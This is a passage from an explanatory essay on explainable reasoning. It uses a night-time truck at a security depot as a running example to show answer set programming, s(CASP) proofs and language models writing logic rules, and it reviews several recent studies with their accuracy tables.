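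People didn't find the paths very helpful either. Three raters judged paths for 30 questions from each set, all of which MHGRN had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true graph's paths scored about 0.36 for making sense and only 0.08 to 0.11 for being relevant to the question and answer. The raters agreed with each other only slightly. They saw the top path for every answer choice, including the wrong ones, which may have lowered the relevance scores.

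The experiment is good evidence against treating these models' attention paths as the reasons for their decisions. It doesn't show that the facts in a knowledge graph are useless for reasoning, because the design didn't require the models to reason with them. The models were also small by current standards.

### Rules with exceptions

In a logic program, removing a fact also removes every conclusion that depends on it. Ordinary logic is too strict for common sense because most everyday knowledge has exceptions. "All birds fly" contradicts "penguins are birds that do not fly", and one can prove anything from a contradiction. A *default rule* avoids the contradiction because it applies only when no exception is known.

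Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming that supports default rules. Suppose a security team considers a truck at a depot at night suspicious unless something explains its presence, and accepts a scheduled delivery as an explanation. The team could write:

```
suspicious(X) :- truck(X), at_depot(X), night, not explained(X).
explained(X)  :- scheduled_delivery(X).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and X stands for any object. The condition "not explained(X)" is true when the program can't derive "explained(X)" from its facts and rules. As a result, adding a fact or rule to the program can remove a conclusion as well as add one (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026, *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*). Logicians call this nonmonotonicity.

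An *answer set* is a set of statements that the program can consistently accept. To test a candidate set S, one fills in the variables and then

1. deletes every rule with a condition "not p" where p is in S;
2. deletes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules;
3. checks that S is the smallest set that satisfies what is left.

Suppose truck 17 is at the depot at night and no delivery is on record. Let S contain three facts (it is a truck, it is at the depot, it is night) plus "truck 17 is suspicious". S doesn't contain "explained", so the first rule stays and loses its last condition. The three facts then imply that the truck is suspicious, and nothing else follows, so S is an answer set. If someone adds a scheduled delivery, the second rule puts "explained" into any acceptable set. Step 1 then deletes the first rule, so nothing supports the conclusion that the truck is suspicious.

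A program can have several answer sets. In an example from Eiter and colleagues, an old donkey goes to a buyer if nothing shows that it is a musician, and any donkey counts as a musician if nothing shows that it has gone to a buyer. Either outcome is consistent with the program. If the solver (the program that computes answer sets) returns the answer set in which the donkey goes to a buyer, the explanation ends with the assumption that it is not a musician, even though the opposite assumption was equally possible. An analyst needs to see that such a line is an assumption, and xASP2, one of the tools in Eiter and colleagues' survey, marks it in a different colour.

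### Searching backwards from the question

Most ASP solvers begin by *grounding* the program, which means writing out each rule for every possible value of its variables. With 1,000 objects, a rule with three variables can have up to a billion versions. Grounding also requires a finite list of values, which is awkward for quantities such as the time of day. *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2018) introduced s(CASP), a system that skips grounding and works backwards from a question to the facts.

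Suppose the analyst asks whether truck 17 is suspicious. s(CASP) finds the rule that could establish this and tries to prove its conditions one by one. The first three are facts. To prove "not explained", it has to show that every possible explanation fails. The program contains only one, a scheduled delivery, and there is no record of it. In plain English the proof is:

```
Truck 17 is suspicious, because
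    it is a truck                              (fact)
    it is at the depot                         (fact)
    it is night                                (fact)
    nothing explains its presence, because
        no delivery is scheduled for truck 17  (no such fact)
```

Once the delivery is on record, the question fails. According to Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, s(CASP) then justifies the negative answer by proving the opposite statement:

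```
Truck 17 is not suspicious, because
    something explains its presence, because
        a delivery is scheduled for truck 17   (fact)
```

The analyst can use the first proof to find the missing fact, because only its last line depends on a fact being absent from the program's records. She calls the dispatcher, learns that an afternoon delivery was running late and that nobody had updated the schedule, and enters the new delivery time. The program then withdraws the alert. If the dispatcher knows nothing about the truck, the analyst has a better reason to send a guard. She couldn't have worked out whom to call from a heat map over the truck or a Shapley value of 0.3 for the hour.

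She also has to know what "no such fact" means. ASP distinguishes between failing to find a delivery and knowing that there is none. With the rule above, every truck becomes suspicious on a night when the schedule fails to load. The team could instead require an explicit fact that no delivery is due, but then the program would raise no alerts during such a failure and might miss a theft. Either choice is defensible, and anyone who reads the rule can see which one the team made, which they couldn't do with a threshold buried in a network.

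Like MYCIN's rule traces, the proof is faithful but doesn't show why the team thought night-time trucks were suspicious. Readable wording can also introduce errors. Eiter and colleagues describe xclingo, a tool that lets a programmer attach a plain-language message to each rule. If the programmer later changes a rule but forgets to update its message, the analyst will read a plausible explanation of the old rule.

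### The facts may come from a black box

The proof uses "it is a truck" and "it is night" as facts, but in practice they may come from a neural detector. Suppose the detector gives each a probability of 0.9. If the errors are independent, the probability that both statements are true is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the errors are related, for example because a dirty lens causes both, that probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. A system that accepts every statement with a probability above 0.85 would accept both and print them without showing the uncertainty. With ten such statements and independent errors, the probability that all are true would be only about 0.35.

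*Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, by Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, describes a robot that uses this kind of threshold when arranging objects on a table. A vision program extracts the objects and their positions from camera images, and whatever it reports with a high enough probability becomes a fact in an ASP program. One of the default rules is that a large object on top of a small one is unstable. When someone asks why it will pick up the blue block first, the robot can answer that it has to put a toy pig on the orange block and that the blue block is in the way.

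Mota and colleagues acknowledge that noisy images, incomplete knowledge or a low threshold can lead to wrong conclusions, but note that the program can withdraw a conclusion when new observations contradict it. If the rules can't determine whether a stack is stable, the robot uses a convolutional network to classify the image instead. An analyst would therefore need to know which judgements came from the rules, because the network's judgements have no proof behind them.

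Default rules can make a detector's mistakes harder to notice. Suppose the depot also accepts a delivery company's logo on the truck as an explanation, and a camera has to recognise it. If the camera misses the logo because of rain, the proof will contain the line "no logo on truck 17 (no such fact)". The program can't distinguish a truck without a logo from one whose logo the camera failed to read. The detector still needs heat maps and shortcut tests, but the analyst now only has to find out why the camera reported a truck, because the proof shows the steps from "truck" to "suspicious".

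### Translating text into logic

The other likely source of error is the person or program that writes the rules. Language models can now do much of this work, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how well they do it.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six language models translate video-game testers' informal instructions into PDDL, a language used by planning programs. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The researchers work for the company Filuta AI and tested the models on real-world tasks. A 4% error rate is low for a single goal that somebody will check, but if a system needs 20 translations, each with an independent 96% chance of being right, it has about a 44% chance of getting them all right.

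The solver will reject a rule with a syntax error, but it can't check whether a valid rule has the intended meaning. A depot manual might state that night deliveries need a permit unless the driver is on staff. A language model could mistranslate this as a rule that a staff driver's presence never needs an explanation. The program would run normally, and its proofs would correctly apply a rule that the depot never adopted.

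A medical example shows both the danger and the benefit of being able to read the result. Gemou and Lamprou (2025), in *A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models*, describe McCoy, which began as a student competition entry in 2023. A language model translates medical texts into ASP rules, and a solver applies them to a patient's symptoms. The programs are small:

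| Disease | Logical terms in the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chickenpox | 66 | 95% |
| Pneumonia | 75 | 100% |
| Common cold | 44 | 100% |

Gemou and Lamprou don't report how many patients they tested or how often the programs gave a false alarm. The example proof is more informative than the accuracy figures. In it, loss of appetite implies a mild fever, which implies a high fever, which partly supports a diagnosis of chickenpox. A doctor would reject this reasoning, since people lose their appetite for many reasons and seldom have a high fever when they do. The diagnosis still matches the symptoms, so a test that checked only the final answers would miss the bad rule.

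McCoy also has to give every patient at least one diagnosis. When the recorded symptoms aren't enough for one, the program may assume additional symptoms, though as few as possible. A healthy person could therefore be diagnosed from symptoms that nobody observed. An analyst can find this requirement by reading one line of the program, but would find a similar tendency in a neural network only by testing it.

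### Language models that write whole rule sets

For *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) gave language models a larger job. Each started with an empty file, 100 training examples, a solver to test its rules and a limit of one hour. It had to write all the rules needed to answer questions about a set of images or videos, such as whether the frisbee in a picture is yellow. The researchers then scored the rules on 200 new questions and averaged three runs. Each entry shows the share of questions answered correctly and the average number of rules:

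| Who wrote the rules | Artificial scenes | Photographs | Videos of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100%, 70 rules | 98.8%, 175 rules | 95.2%, 81 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100%, 88 rules | 97.5%, 343 rules | 95.3%, 103 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100%, 132 rules | 92.8%, 274 rules | 92.7%, 70 rules |
| GPT-5 | 98.7%, 111 rules | 41.8%, 65 rules | 86.7%, 64 rules |
| People | 100%, 64 rules | 77.5%, 57 rules | None available |

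Three of the models did at least as well as the handwritten rules where a comparison was possible. But the programs used exact descriptions of every scene and question, supplied by the datasets, instead of images. The scores therefore measure only the quality of the rules, and a real vision system would add its own errors. The scoring was also generous for open questions, such as those about colours, because an answer counted as right if it was among those the rules allowed.

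The type of error matters because an analyst knows she has to decide for herself when the rules give no answer. Across all the tests, Sonnet's rules failed on 2.5% of questions, and nearly all of these failures (2.3 percentage points) were wrong answers. GPT-5's rules failed on 27.6%, split about evenly between wrong and missing answers. The better rule sets therefore fail less often, but they seldom give any warning when they do. Smaller models did much worse, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, stopped in every run before writing a single rule.

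A program can also learn rules from examples. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Llama 3.3, translate only the sentences of short stories into logical facts. A separate program then searched for the shortest rules that correctly answered questions about the stories. It learned, for instance, that people start carrying an object when they pick it up and stop when they drop it. The researchers supplied one general default, that whatever is true stays true until something ends it.

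The stories came from bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks with four characters, six places and three objects each. The system solved 15 tasks perfectly without help. It solved another after the researchers added a rule for counting, and scored 97.8% on one more after they simplified the problem. It couldn't solve the remaining three, partly because there were too many possible rules to search. Two of the three also required knowledge that the stories leave out, such as the fact that a person who has gone to a place is then there. This seriously limits learning common-sense knowledge from text, because people leave such knowledge unsaid.

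The evidence so far is against leaving out the solver and having the language model apply the rules as well. In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on ASP programs. The models did fairly well at judging whether a statement follows from a program and at checking a proposed answer set. They struggled to compute an answer set themselves, and did worse on real programs than on artificial ones. Newer models may do better, but without a solver the analyst would still lose the guarantee that the printed steps produced the answer.

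### The case against written rules

The effort of writing rules has held this approach back for decades. Tudor and colleagues, some of whom develop s(CASP), note that people have been adding to Cyc by hand for 40 years, and that it needs more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. They argue that s(CASP) can do the same kind of reasoning with a handful of mechanisms. This simplifies the reasoning, but the knowledge still has to be written as rules. Language models can now write rules within an hour, but someone has to check them. At two minutes per rule, reading Opus's 343 rules for the photographs would take more than 11 hours. The handwritten set has only 57 rules, but it gets more than a fifth of the questions wrong.

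Higuera Ruiz and colleagues also point out that handwritten rules don't transfer to a domain that describes things differently. If a new detector at the depot reports "lorry" instead of "truck", the rule for suspicious trucks will no longer apply. As defenders of logic reply, such a failure is easy to diagnose once somebody looks. If the analyst asks about the lorry, the proof will show that the program has no record of a truck. But she probably won't ask, because the system raises no alert. A team could reduce this risk by having the program report every object that no rule mentions.

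Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. A truck may be at the depot at night because it has broken down, because snow has closed the road or because the driver is asleep. Each missing exception causes false alarms. With default rules, the repair is at least cheap:

```
explained(X) :- broken_down(X).
```

The original rule stays as it is, and the new exception appears in later proofs. According to Tudor and colleagues, a family of algorithms called FOLD can learn such exceptions from data. Given one bird that flies and a penguin that doesn't, FOLD learns that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and that penguins are abnormal. Tudor and colleagues claim that these rules are about as accurate as deep learning. That may hold for tables of named features, but an image has to go through a detector first. A thief who has read or guessed the rules can also exploit an exception by opening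 the hood and pretending that the engine has failed. The team would then need an exception to the exception, such as that a breakdown doesn't count as an explanation unless the driver has reported it.

A proof can also become too long to read. If every conclusion needs four conditions and each of those needs four more, a proof three levels deep ends in 64 facts. Searching backwards helps because s(CASP) explores only the knowledge that the question requires, while many other solvers have to compute a complete answer set (*CASPR*, 2021). Tudor and colleagues add that s(CASP) can present its proofs as navigable web pages, so an analyst could start with the top line and read further only where she has doubts. Even so, the short excerpt from McCoy's chickenpox proof lists loss of appetite as a symptom three times. In the experiments with apartment prices, people who could see a simple model's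 weights corrected its worst mistake less than people who couldn't, so an analyst with a complete proof might still overlook the line about the fever.

The sources disagree about how large these systems can get. Tudor and colleagues say that solvers that ground their programs can't scale to large stores of knowledge, while Mota and colleagues write that people around the world use modern ASP solvers to reason efficiently with such stores. The answer probably depends on the program, since a rule with five variables may be harder to ground than a rule with one.

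### Common sense without written rules

One argument for written knowledge used to be that neural models lacked common sense. In tests by Raman and colleagues, the model without a graph answered only 53.4% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. Borroto and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 alone did considerably worse overall than a system that combined a language model with handwritten rules.

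Those models are now several generations old. Current language models answer most questions in the older multiple-choice tests correctly without a graph or written rules, so low scores are no longer a good reason to add either. Sonnet and Opus also succeeded at writing rules, which suggests that such models have much of the necessary knowledge and can state it explicitly. It is less clear how they compare with a good set of rules on unfamiliar cases. A fair test would give a current model and a logic program the same facts about new situations, including rare exceptions, and count the errors of each.

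Even if a language model scored perfectly, its sensible paragraph about the missing delivery might be a rationalisation, so the analyst at the depot couldn't rely on it to show how the model reached its decision, as she can with the proof.

A language model does have an advantage over the two-line program at the start, because it can generate explanations such as breakdowns, snow and sleeping drivers without anyone listing them first. Borroto and colleagues suggest using language models to fill in a logic program's background rules, which their own system doesn't yet do. At the depot, a language model could generate 50 reasons why a truck might be there at night, and the security team could decide which to accept before the program goes into use. The team would need to read them carefully, since a language model also produced the rule that derived a high fever from a poor appetite.
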